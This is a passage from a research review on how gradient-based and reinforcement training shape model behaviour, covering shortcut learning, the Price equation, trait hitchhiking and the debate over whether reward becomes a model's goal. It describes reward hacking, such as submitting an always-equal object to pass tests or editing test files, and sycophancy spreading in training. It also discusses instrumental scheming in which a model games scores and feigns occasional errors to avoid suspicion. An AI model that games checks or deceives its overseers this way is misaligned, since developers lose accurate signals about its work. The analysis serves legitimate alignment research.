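A network trained to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities reached 94.6% accuracy on average but only 40.4% on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large outputs so that predictions never become confident enough for the error signal to vanish. It raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%, with four settings tuned for the task.

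The paper's best-known result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour matches its label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. But the dataset's designers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Colour was the better predictor during training, and even a learner without starvation would have had good reason to use it. Spectral decoupling reached 68.4% on the test images, but its settings were chosen using test performance.

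*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses controlled experiments to separate how well a cue predicts the label (*predictivity*) from how easily a network can use it (*availability*). The researchers generated data with an intended cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often but had a larger scale. When the shortcut's scale was large enough, networks with ReLU units relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it.

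This limits what we can learn from the two-cue policy, which is also a linear model. Its cues never disagree, so nothing in training corrects the initial split. If they disagreed on some examples, enough training would mostly correct the split in a linear model, but Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that it might not in a deep network.

Vanishing error signals are only part of the explanation, because linear networks can still acquire a bias in other ways. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study data in which most examples share the shortcut. In their analysis, the remaining error along each feature shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size, *t* is time, and λ is larger for features that more examples share. If one feature has four times the λ of another, its error falls to about 2% of its initial value by the time the other's falls to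 37%. They find that the shortcut can keep a large influence after training, even with spectral decoupling.

A network may also contain a starved feature that doesn't affect its answers. Vasudeva and colleagues used images with a digit in the top half, which matched the label 95% of the time, and a car or truck in the bottom half, which always matched it. In the worst group of test images, a network trained with SGD was right less than 1% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on balanced data raised this to 71%, so the lower layers had already learned a good deal about vehicles. With Adam, accuracy rose from 14% to 85% after the same retraining. In a simpler test with a coloured patch that switched sides, networks scored 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD did better than Adam in their faint-pixel test, so neither optimiser protects against shortcuts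 in general.

### Simplicity bias

Gradient starvation makes the first cue that produces reward especially important. *Simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to learn simpler features earlier, would explain why shortcuts often come first. But it is hard to define "simple" without looking at what the network learned. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several candidates from earlier work, including features that vary slowly across inputs, features that a linear model can read from an untrained network, and functions with short descriptions. These don't always agree, so an explanation based on simplicity needs a good measure chosen in advance.

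Simplicity can also favour the intended behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that a network may learn what its trainers meant when their grading errors follow a more complicated pattern than the intended behaviour. A tired grader's scattered mistakes would fit this description. Errors caused by the always-equal object probably do not, because the same trick works wherever a test checks for equality, whereas programs that solve the tasks need a different algorithm for each one.

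The amount of training data also affects which rules a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks balance a rule's added complexity against how much better it predicts the data. More examples can therefore rule out a trivial shortcut, but they can also lead the network to learn a complicated and unreliable cue.

The evidence from language models is less direct. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, start from an earlier analysis of a simplified form of attention, in which gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first. They prove that sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that needs much more computation, spreads its early learning more evenly over the features. To get a similar effect with less computation,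 they changed the training data instead. They used a much smaller model to find the roughly 38% of worked mathematics problems on which the loss fell slowly, then repeated those problems in the data used to fine-tune four models of 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by up to 18% in relative terms. Repeating random examples made little difference, and repeating easy ones made the models worse. This fits the idea that easy features crowd out harder ones, but the experiment measured accuracy, not features, and practice on harder problems might have helped for other reasons.

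Work on language models also uses "gradient starvation" for different problems. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) stays close to the original meaning, arguing that common and easy tokens take up most of the gradient before a model learns the rare ones that matter. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) studies reinforcement learning that partly reuses a teacher model's answers, and uses the term for tokens that get almost no gradient because the policy gives them very low probability. The two-cue policy has the same property, since its gradient contains the factor π(1 − π), which is close to zero when π is near 0 or 1. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) applies the term to the signal lost when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. These uses of the term don't establish that one cue starves another when a language model trains on a proxy reward.

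### Sensitivity and causal responsibility

Suppose the two-cue policy has already learned the intended behaviour, with an intended weight of 3 and a shortcut weight of 0. It acts with probability 0.95. Removing the intended cue would lower this to 0.50, and removing the shortcut would change nothing, so the intended cue is responsible for all of the policy's success above chance. Yet the gradient is 0.045 for the intended weight and 0.090 for the shortcut weight. In the next step of gradient descent, the shortcut accounts for 80% of the rise in the logit, as before.

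This happens because a weight's gradient depends on the activity entering it and on the error signal, and the shortcut cue is active even though the policy ignores it. The gradient is the direction in which a small step of a given length raises the expected reward fastest, whether or not the model used the weights that the step changes. Strengthening only the intended weight would be closer to rewarding the computation that produced the action, but it would raise the logit less than half as much.

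Two things limit the damage. First, the shared error signal is now less than a fifth of its initial size, so under gradient descent a well-learned honest solution in turn leaves little gradient for the shortcut. Adam weakens this protection because it divides by the recent size of the gradient, so it can keep taking fairly large steps when gradients are small but consistent. Second, in a deeper network, the error signal must pass through a unit's outgoing weights to reach the layers below. Those layers don't learn to improve a feature that the output ignores until the outgoing weights have grown, so credit in the lower layers follows actual use more closely than credit at the top.

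Some algorithms do assign credit by influence. Young (2022) describes one in *Hindsight Network Credit Assignment*, for networks whose units choose their outputs at random, which ordinary backpropagation cannot train directly. REINFORCE credits whatever output each unit chose. Young's method uses the probability that the units immediately above would have done the same thing if the unit had chosen differently. On a digit-recognition task with a reward for correct guesses, this greatly reduced the noise in the updates, and the networks learned better. Both methods have the same average update, so measuring influence this way gives a more precise estimate of the gradient, which is still a measure of sensitivity.

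In the sorting task, a feature that represents how the tests compare results could be active while the model writes an honest solution. If the feature tends to be more active in passing answers than in failing ones, training can strengthen its connection to the output even though it didn't help produce the passing answers. Researchers disagree about how often reward reinforces the reasoning behind an answer rather than only the answer itself.

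One study suggests that training can credit internal features other than those that do the useful computation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on single mathematics problems of varying difficulty and compared which features grew stronger. Easy problems strengthened features that respond to completed arithmetic, such as the equals sign in "4 · 2 = 8". Hard problems strengthened features that respond to words such as "therefore", "so" and "is", and the models' answers got longer. The paper interprets this as a sign that training reinforced the appearance of reasoning more than calculation. That is plausible, but the paper identifies features by the words that activate them, and a feature that responds to "therefore" could also help the model plan its next step.

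## Which behaviours gain probability, written as equations

Backpropagation computes a number for every weight, but developers want to know how training changes behaviour, such as how often a model games its tests. Adding up the effects of all the weight changes on any measurable behaviour gives the rate at which it increases or decreases.

### The inner-product rule

Let *U* be the objective that training raises, such as the expected proxy reward. Let *x* be any smoothly varying number that depends on the weights, such as the probability of submitting the always-equal object, or the strength of an internal feature on a particular prompt. With very small steps, plain gradient ascent moves each weight *w*ᵢ at the rate ∂*U*/∂*w*ᵢ. By the chain rule, *x* then changes at the rate

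d*x*/d*t* = Σ (∂*x*/∂*w*ᵢ)(∂*U*/∂*w*ᵢ) = ∇*x* · ∇*U*

This sum is the *inner product* of the two gradients. A weight contributes only if both *x* and *U* are sensitive to it. If the weight changes that raise *U* also tend to raise *x*, *x* grows, whether or not anyone meant to reward it, and if they tend to lower *x*, it shrinks.

Every training prompt for the policy with two cues contained both cues, but training still changes how likely the policy is to act when only one is present. Let *x* be the probability of acting when only the shortcut cue is present. At the start, the gradient of *U* is 0.25 for the intended weight and 0.50 for the shortcut weight, and the gradient of *x* is 0 and 0.50 for the same two weights. So *x* grows at a rate of 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The probability of acting when only the intended cue is present grows at 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a quarter as fast.

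If *U* is the objective for a single training example, the same inner product estimates how much that example contributed to *x*. Many data attribution methods are based on this estimate.

Other optimisers change the rule. In Frank's form, the update is **M f** + **b** + ξ, and taking its inner product with ∇*x* gives

Δ*x* ≈ ∇*x* · **M**∇*U* + ∇*x* · **b** + ∇*x* · ξ

The Adam-like step used **M** to move both weights equally, so the probability of acting on the shortcut alone grew only about twice as fast as the probability of acting on the intended cue alone. Momentum enters through the middle term, so it can change a behaviour even if the current batch is unrelated to that behaviour.

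### Equal rewards, unequal growth

Shang and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to their simplified policy over whole answers. Each answer *y* has a fixed list of features φ(*y*), and its logit is the inner product of those features with the weights. Their Proposition 1 gives the rate at which the logit changes:

π(*y*)A(*y*)‖φ(*y*)‖² + Σ π(*z*)A(*z*) φ(*z*)·φ(*y*), summed over the other answers *z*

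The advantage A uses the policy's current average reward as its baseline. The first term is the contribution of *y* itself, where ‖φ(*y*)‖² is the squared length of its feature list. The second term adds the contributions of the other answers, each multiplied by the overlap between that answer's features and those of *y*.

Suppose the features are *orthonormal*, meaning every list has length one and no two lists overlap. The second term is then zero, and each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. In the sorting task, suppose the policy writes an honest solution 5% of the time, uses the shortcut 25% of the time, and fails otherwise. The average reward is then 0.30.

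| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.05 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.035 |
| Shortcut | 0.25 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.175 |
| Failure | 0.70 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.210 |

The shortcut's logit grows five times as fast as the honest solution's, although both earn the same reward. The policy already writes the shortcut five times as often, so the shortcut accounts for five times as much of the average update.

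An answer's probability depends on how its logit compares with the others. Following the same rule through many small steps gives these results:

| Share of answers that pass | Honest solution | Shortcut | Honest share of passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 5.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 43.8% | 12.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 85.5% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 1.6% | 97.4% | 1.6% |

The honest solution always has a positive advantage, and its logit keeps rising. The solution still ends up less likely than at the start because the shortcut's logit rises faster.

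Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a general version of this for a policy that mixes several fixed behaviours. Any behaviour that earns less than the highest average reward eventually disappears. Among those that tie for the highest, whichever starts out more likely keeps increasing its lead over the others.

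This gain depends on the optimiser. Frank's framework includes the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its weights. In the sorting example, this cancels the factor π, so the logits change at 0.70, 0.70 and −0.30. The honest solution then remains one sixth of the passing answers. When 99% of answers pass, it makes up 16.5% of all answers, about ten times its share under plain gradient ascent with the same rewards.

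### Growth without reward

Because of the second term of Proposition 1, a behaviour's logit can grow before the policy has produced that behaviour. Suppose that editing the test file is so unlikely that no sampled answer does it, and that its features have an overlap of 0.5 with those of the shortcut and none with those of the other answers. The behaviour's own contribution is practically zero, but the overlap with the shortcut still raises its logit at a rate of 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.0875, 2.5 times as fast as the honest solution's. The reward for editing the test file has no effect until the behaviour is common enough to appear in samples.

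Overlap can also lower a behaviour's logit. If editing the test file also had an overlap of 0.5 with the failures, the failures would contribute 0.5 × −0.21 = −0.105, and the logit for editing the file would fall slightly. Predicting whether a shortcut will spread to a new behaviour therefore requires knowing what that behaviour shares with both successful and unsuccessful answers. In Khalifa and colleagues' model, hacking spread from rewriting a check to hard-coding test values. Overlap may explain this spread, but they did not measure it.

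Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model in which the connection is known by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on 1,500 transcripts featuring two personas. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Every response begins with the persona's name, and after fine-tuning the model chose each name about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers, and the model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the underlying questions were the same.

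No reward favoured refusing questions labelled B. The refusals spread because training made the model more likely to respond as Alice whichever label it saw. The same pattern appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and also when the two personas differed in the language of their reasoning (English or Chinese) instead of their names. The researchers deliberately built in this connection, so the experiment shows what such a connection can do but not how often one arises in ordinary training.

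### Harmful, benign and beneficial reward errors

How fast an answer gains probability depends on its current probability and its features as well as its reward, so two equally large errors in a proxy reward can have very different effects. Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by whether they slow, speed up or hardly affect the growth of the true reward.

In the best-known harmful error, a bad answer gets a higher proxy reward than the best answer, which can lead to reward hacking. In a second kind, the bad answer's proxy reward is above the policy's starting average but below the best answer's. If the bad answer is initially more likely than the best one, the policy can then get stuck on it for a long time. The shortcut in the sorting example falls between these two definitions because it gets the same reward as the honest solution. When rewards are tied, which answer training favours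 depends on the starting probabilities.

A reward error can be harmless if the mistaken reward is still below the policy's starting average. If a failing program should get 0 but gets 0.2, and the average is 0.30, its advantage is still negative (0.2 − 0.30 = −0.10), so training will usually make it less likely, unless it shares many features with successful answers. But a mistaken reward below the average can do harm if it underrates the best answer.

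An error can also be benign if it affects only answers that the policy hardly ever produces. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors barely change the result of training, but only if the answers' starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose the feature lists have length one and the reward error is 1. Keeping the policy within 0.01 of the one trained on correct rewards (in *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers) then requires a starting probability below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and below about four in a hundred billion for two. In these units, the failures' logit in the sorting example falls by only about 0.2 in the first unit of time, so the proof gives little assurance about a rare shortcut over a long run.

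Errors in a proxy reward can be beneficial. Suppose the best answer is rare at first, and a mediocre answer with a fairly high true reward is much more common. Training on the true reward raises the mediocre answer's logit faster, which lowers the probability of the best answer. Once nearly all answers are mediocre, the average reward is close to the mediocre answer's reward and the gradient almost vanishes. The best answer still has a positive advantage, but it is too rare to contribute much to the gradient. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low reward prevents this stall, and the policy moves directly toward the best answer.

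Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best answer starts with probability *p*, training on the true reward takes time of at least order *p*^(−14/13), while training on the incorrect proxy takes at most order 1/*p*. The difference between these times grows without limit as *p* shrinks, but their guaranteed ratio grows slowly, increasing only by a factor of about 2.9 when *p* becomes a million times smaller. They also simulate a policy whose best answer earns 1, mediocre answer earns 0.8 and other answers earn −1. The policy first settled on the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. When the mediocre answer earned −1 instead, the policy went directly to the best one.

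If the best and mediocre answers have opposing features, each step toward the mediocre answer makes the best one less likely, and the policy may never reach it. If their features are similar, progress on the mediocre answer also helps the best one, and a middling reward may even be necessary when the two are extremely similar. For example, a program that sorts correctly but crashes on an empty list probably shares many features with a full solution, while one that hard-codes the outputs for two of three tests probably shares far fewer. A reward based on the share of tests passed could still score both programs the same.

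### Testing these ideas on language models

Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at first, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards generally worked well.

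This result depends on the model sometimes following both instructions by chance, because otherwise the all-or-nothing reward is always zero. Some cases with very unequal instructions were exceptions, because the model quickly learned both with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The starting probabilities therefore only partly explain which reward works.

A second experiment concerned *reward models*, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the preferred answer above the alternatives. This measure counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues' version ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average reward, since training should not make those answers more likely.

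The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and checked which measure best predicted the rise in true reward. The new measure usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the rise stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to answers the policy rarely writes did not consistently help. The "true" reward was the score of another reward model, although the researchers saw similar trends when they used a different one or had a GPT model judge the answers. The experiment modestly supports the theory but gives little reason to rely on any of these measures alone.

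The theory simplifies ordinary training by assuming that the policy's logits are linear in fixed features, that training uses exact gradients instead of sampled answers, and that there is only one prompt. The first assumption may matter most for predicting unrewarded behaviour, because in a real network the overlap between two answers is the inner product of the gradients of their logits, and this changes as the network learns. An overlap of 0.5 at the start of training may be much larger or smaller a thousand steps later. The second assumption also matters, because an exact gradient includes even answers that a finite run would never sample.

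### The Price equation

Biologists have a similar rule for how traits spread in a population. George Price published it in 1970, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models. Let *s*(*y*) measure how much of some trait an answer has, and let *T* be the average of *s* over the policy's answers. An update multiplies each answer's probability by some factor ω(*y*). The new probabilities must add up to one, so the average of ω under the old policy is 1. The change in the average trait is therefore

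Δ*T* = average of ω*s* − average of *s* = Cov(ω, *s*)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. In biology, ω is an organism's relative fitness, meaning how many offspring it leaves compared with the average. If an individual's trait can also change between generations, the equation gains a second term, the average of ωΔ*s*. Biologists call the first term *selection* and the second *transmission*.

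Suppose that in the sorting task every shortcut answer defines a Python class, as do 20% of honest solutions and 10% of failures. At first, 33% of all answers define a class. By the time half the answers pass, the shortcut is 1.75 times as likely as at first, honest solutions are 1.24 times as likely, and failures are 0.71 times as likely. If the share of answers that define a class stays the same within each group, the overall share rises to 50%. The covariance accounts for the entire rise, although defining a class earns no reward in itself.

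Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it to the tail of the long-tailed widowbird. Females prefer males with long tails, but by their account, artificially lengthening a male's tail does not give him more surviving descendants. They first tracked hitchhiking in a simulated policy with 8,192 prompt-answer pairs, where a trait was correlated with answer quality but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when it was linked to high quality and less common when linked to low quality.

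They then trained a half-billion-parameter language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Prompts included a hint from the user, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model picked a wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the final test. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no hints, sycophancy stayed near zero. Price equation estimates from sampled answers matched the final change in sycophancy to within 0.033 in every condition.

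Following a hint that is usually right causes the model to earn more reward, so this example is closer to a shortcut that works during training than to a trait that only accompanies success, such as the widowbird's tail.

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. They found the features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many simpler patterns. Over 20 training steps, features initially associated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so any given answer produced the same feature activity throughout, which made the transmission term zero. In ordinary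 training, the direction that represents a trait can rotate, so a fixed measurement may stop tracking it.

### What the equation can and cannot predict

The Price equation is true by definition, so the close agreement in these experiments mainly shows that a limited number of samples can estimate it well. The agreement cannot show whether training works like evolution. The equation also needs ω, which can be computed only from the updated policy, so Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast new ones. In their experiment, most features levelled off after three to five steps while the model's accuracy kept improving, so a feature's initial link to reward suggested which way it would move but not how far.

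The inner-product rule is more useful for prediction because it requires only the current gradients. But it is accurate only for small steps and doesn't give later gradients. Long-range prediction would require a separate theory of how the policy and its features change together.

Fitness can also differ from reward, though the two are easy to confuse. In the sorting example, the honest solution and the shortcut have the same reward, but their growth factors are 1.24 and 1.75. A researcher who calculated only how a trait varies with reward would miss this difference. That calculation gives the right rate of change under the natural gradient, but not in general under other optimisers.

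In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) traces the Price equation and backpropagation to the same piece of calculus, which splits a change into parts by varying one factor while holding the others fixed. Frank emphasises that the split only describes the change, and that saying selection caused one part requires a further assumption about what would have happened otherwise. The same caution applies to training. In the sorting task, class definitions spread because they occurred with the shortcut, but the covariance would be the same if they had helped answers pass.

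Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, criticises Frank's force-metric-bias law along similar lines. Grimmer accepts that the law is a real unification but calls it "taxonomic rather than generative", because it can label the parts of an existing algorithm without showing what evolutionary process would produce them. By Grimmer's stricter standard, plain stochastic gradient descent can faithfully simulate evolution with the right kind of random noise, but Adam also needs a change to its momentum. Evolutionary results therefore don't automatically carry over to training with Adam.

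Even with these limits, developers can use the equation to monitor a trait that worries them, such as sycophancy, by measuring at each checkpoint whether answers with that trait are gaining probability. Soubki and colleagues also suggest subtracting a penalty for the trait from the reward. Both methods require someone to think of the trait in advance and find a reliable way to score it. The *behavioural selection model* applies similar reasoning to the motives behind a model's behaviour, which are much harder to score.

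### PRICE-RL

*PRICE-RL* (2026) uses the split between selection and transmission during training itself. It is a reinforcement learning algorithm for designing biological sequences such as proteins, where testing a design is expensive and a cheaper prediction of its quality often serves as the proxy reward. The algorithm divides every update into a selection part, which shifts probability among sequences the policy already produces, and a transmission part, which moves the policy toward new kinds of sequence. It then calculates the ratio

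ρ = |selection part| / (|selection part| + |transmission part|)

A controller steers this ratio toward a target based on how smoothly the reward varies between similar sequences. The ratio also serves as a warning of reward hacking. With a deliberately weak proxy, this warning triggered in all 16 runs, on average 18.6 rounds before a more conventional alarm based on the proxy's variance. It still worked when moderate noise was added to the proxy.

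The algorithm also performed well as a search method. On a set of 149,361 variants of the protein GB1, it tied with AdaLead, a rival method, after 500 queries and did 12.4% better after 8,000. It also found 2.5 times as many distinct variants in the top 1%. On an artificial problem designed to mislead search methods, it found the best solution in every run, while AdaLead missed it up to 20% of the time.

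The evidence for the warning is narrower. The ratio raised its alarm an average of 18.6 rounds before another alarm did, but that doesn't establish how early either alarm comes relative to a fall in true quality. The test also used a weak proxy, so it can't show how often the ratio raises a false alarm when the proxy is sound. The developers report that the split also works for policies that write one token at a time, as language models do, but they checked only that the two parts still add up to the full update. That is a matter of arithmetic and doesn't show that the ratio would detect reward hacking in a language model.

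The split also differs from Soubki and colleagues' split. In theirs, transmission is always zero for a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, because an answer that flatters the user is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. A language model also gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so the designers choose where to draw the line between answers it already produces and new ones.

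## Whether training reinforces the outcome or the reasoning behind it

The growth equations apply to any measurable trait, including traits of the reasoning that leads to an answer. In the sorting task, a model might consider submitting the always-equal object, decide against it, and write an honest solution that earns the reward. Training could then strengthen the decision to be honest, the habit of looking for loopholes in the tests, or both.

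### Reward as reinforcement

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, and that these usually concern something other than reward. Many people had expected a capable system trained on reward to end up wanting reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that earns a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one.

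Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. At that moment, the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the update strengthens links such as the one between seeing trash and grabbing it. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, its decisions still come from computations about trash, because it has never been rewarded for acting to get the button pressed. It even has a reason not to press the button itself, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

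Turner also argued that a reward shouldn't be read as a measure of how good an outcome is. This part of the argument fits the policy gradient well, since the reward enters the update only as a multiplier.

The claim about earlier computations is harder to state precisely. Turner revised it within months, because reward can also create new computations. In a footnote, Turner treats it as a claim about how updates depend on the current weights. For example, a creature that already runs from wolves needs only a small change to run from bears, because it can reuse the computations it already has. Under the inner-product rule, this means the gradient for a rewarded action overlaps heavily with the gradients for similar existing behaviours. That is plausible, but someone has to measure the overlap in each case.

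Readers also disagreed about what "maximising reward" means. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* offers a narrower version of the claim, that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. One reader replied that Turner mostly meant the number the scoring code stores, not the reward function. The always-equal object scores perfectly on the function the developers wrote, without breaking into the training system and overwriting the stored score. The reader took Turner to say that trained systems generally won't overwrite the score, however capable they become. On that reading, ordinary reward hacking is no counterexample to Turner, because a model that learns to fool tests is doing what training reinforced.

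### Optimal policies and planning

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to reach the best possible policy for their reward, provided they cover every state and action. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding states to the states that lead to them, so a large reward anywhere eventually affects decisions everywhere. Turner argued that these proofs don't rule out a policy that ignores reward, because real training never meets their condition. A robot that tried every possible action, for example, would soon destroy itself. People can likewise know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and never seek it out.

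Critics had a better objection that doesn't depend on a proof of convergence. Once a model understands its situation, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will score higher than trying to do the task, wherever the two differ. Gradient descent should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Limited exploration would prevent this only if reward matched success at the task almost perfectly during training, which one critic called an extremely strong condition.

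Turner had answered a version of this argument in the essay. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it produced humans who don't try to have as many children as possible. Selection also favours everything that reliably accompanies reward. If a maze gives reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red objects. A defender added that a system might come to favour the task early, while task and reward still coincide, and later act to keep that preference.

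These replies are strongest when the reward is nearly right. When the tests are weak, some programs pass without doing the task, so a policy that attends to what the tests accept will outscore one that attends only to sorting, and selection can favor it. But the resulting model need not care about reward in general, because a narrower interest in passing tests would get the same score.

Systems that plan raise a separate difficulty. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, trains a network to estimate how good a position is, then uses those estimates to search through possible moves. One critic argued that this search makes the whole system a reward maximiser. On this view, enough search corrects the network's mistakes, and the system will sacrifice pieces or territory to make a win more certain because only winning earns reward. Turner answered that most of AlphaZero's strength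 comes from searching over learned estimates, so the system might pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. The critic is right that more search would correct the error of overvaluing captures. But AlphaZero's search covers only board positions and the rules for who wins, so the example can't show whether a system pursues winning or the stored reward number.

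Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn from scored attempts without planning through a model of the environment. Critics pointed out that many older warnings about reinforcement learning concerned planning systems, so facts about PPO cannot refute them. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* adds that developers pursue high reward and keep the algorithms that achieve it. Turner agreed that this selection pressure exists but thought it was probably too weak to make reward a policy's goal.

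The argument has another weakness when applied to language models. In 2022 Turner asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. In 2025 Turner corrected this, noting that a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be there from the start, and training may well reinforce them. The proposed mechanism stays the same, but it now predicts that some models will learn to pursue reward. Turner says that how often this happens is an empirical question.

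### Motives that fit the same training record

The *behavioural selection model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reasons from the behaviour that training favours to the motives that could produce it. It applies to *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations in a network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to keep it, and patterns that are more likely to begin with have an advantage. For two patterns, this amounts to

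odds after training = odds before training × ratio of how strongly training selects each

If both patterns lead to the same answers and the same rewards, the ratio is 1, and only the starting odds distinguish them. (Plain gradient ascent would also widen the lead of the more common pattern, as it did for the shortcut in the sorting example.)

Three kinds of motive could all lead a model to submit the always-equal object:

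| Motive | Reason for submitting the object | Likely behaviour when new options appear |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The object will pass the tests | Looks for new ways to raise the score |
| Instrumental | A good score keeps the model in use, which serves some long-term goal | Pursues that goal, possibly against the developers |
| Patchwork | Tricks of this kind have worked on such tasks | Repeats familiar tricks and is less likely to invent new ones |

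A thought experiment in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* illustrates the instrumental case. Aliens train a captive human to predict alien text, and operate on the human's brain after each mistake. The human notices that the answer key is visible and copies it, making an occasional deliberate error to avoid suspicion. The aliens see excellent predictions, but the human doesn't care about the score and only wants to avoid surgery. One reader objected that the human already has goals before training, whereas an untrained network has none. That objection is weaker for a language model, which has learned many habits before reinforcement learning starts.

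The differences matter most after training. A model that seeks reward in general may try unfamiliar strategies if they would raise its score, while a model with only narrow habits tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to use a strategy unlike any that earned reward before. Developers who see only that a model games its tests can't tell which kind of model they have.

A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence of its motive, as it was for Beigi and colleagues' model, but it is not proof, because the text may be an incomplete or inaccurate description of the computation behind the answer.

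When rewards are tied, the behavioural selection model's predictions depend mostly on the prior, which is hard to measure. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly describes a simulated learner whose final solution can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to explore first. Geodesic therefore concentrates on what a language model has learned just before reinforcement learning starts. One of the developers of the behavioural selection model has said that it leaves out the effect of a system's reflection on its own motives, which might matter more than selection. Systems that share memories or learn while in use could also change their motives after training ends.

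### When reward-seeking might emerge

*Physics of RL* presents a small mathematical model of when training favours reward-seeking. It calls a network a reward-seeker if, across many environments, it habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning, whether it wants reward for its own sake or for some other end. Training need not produce a reward-seeker, since a network could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation without representing reward at all. But the paper cites earlier experiments where reward-seeking reasoning appeared though no one had tried to produce it.

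In a single environment, the expected reward is

*J* = *p r* + (1 − *p*) *l*

where *p* is the share of rollouts that contain reward-seeking reasoning, *r* is the average reward of those rollouts, and *l* is the average reward of the rest. The difference *r* − *l* is the *skill gap*. Both skills improve with practice, and each improves faster the more often the policy uses it. At first *p* is tiny, so nearly all the practice goes to the local skill, meaning task-specific habits that earn reward without any thought of it.

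Under plain gradient ascent on *J*, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *l*), which is very slow while *p* is small. If the local skill catches up before reward-seeking becomes dominant, *r* − *l* falls to zero and the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears. Reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with a large enough advantage and the local skill improves slowly. It can also do so without an initial advantage if its own skill improves unusually fast.

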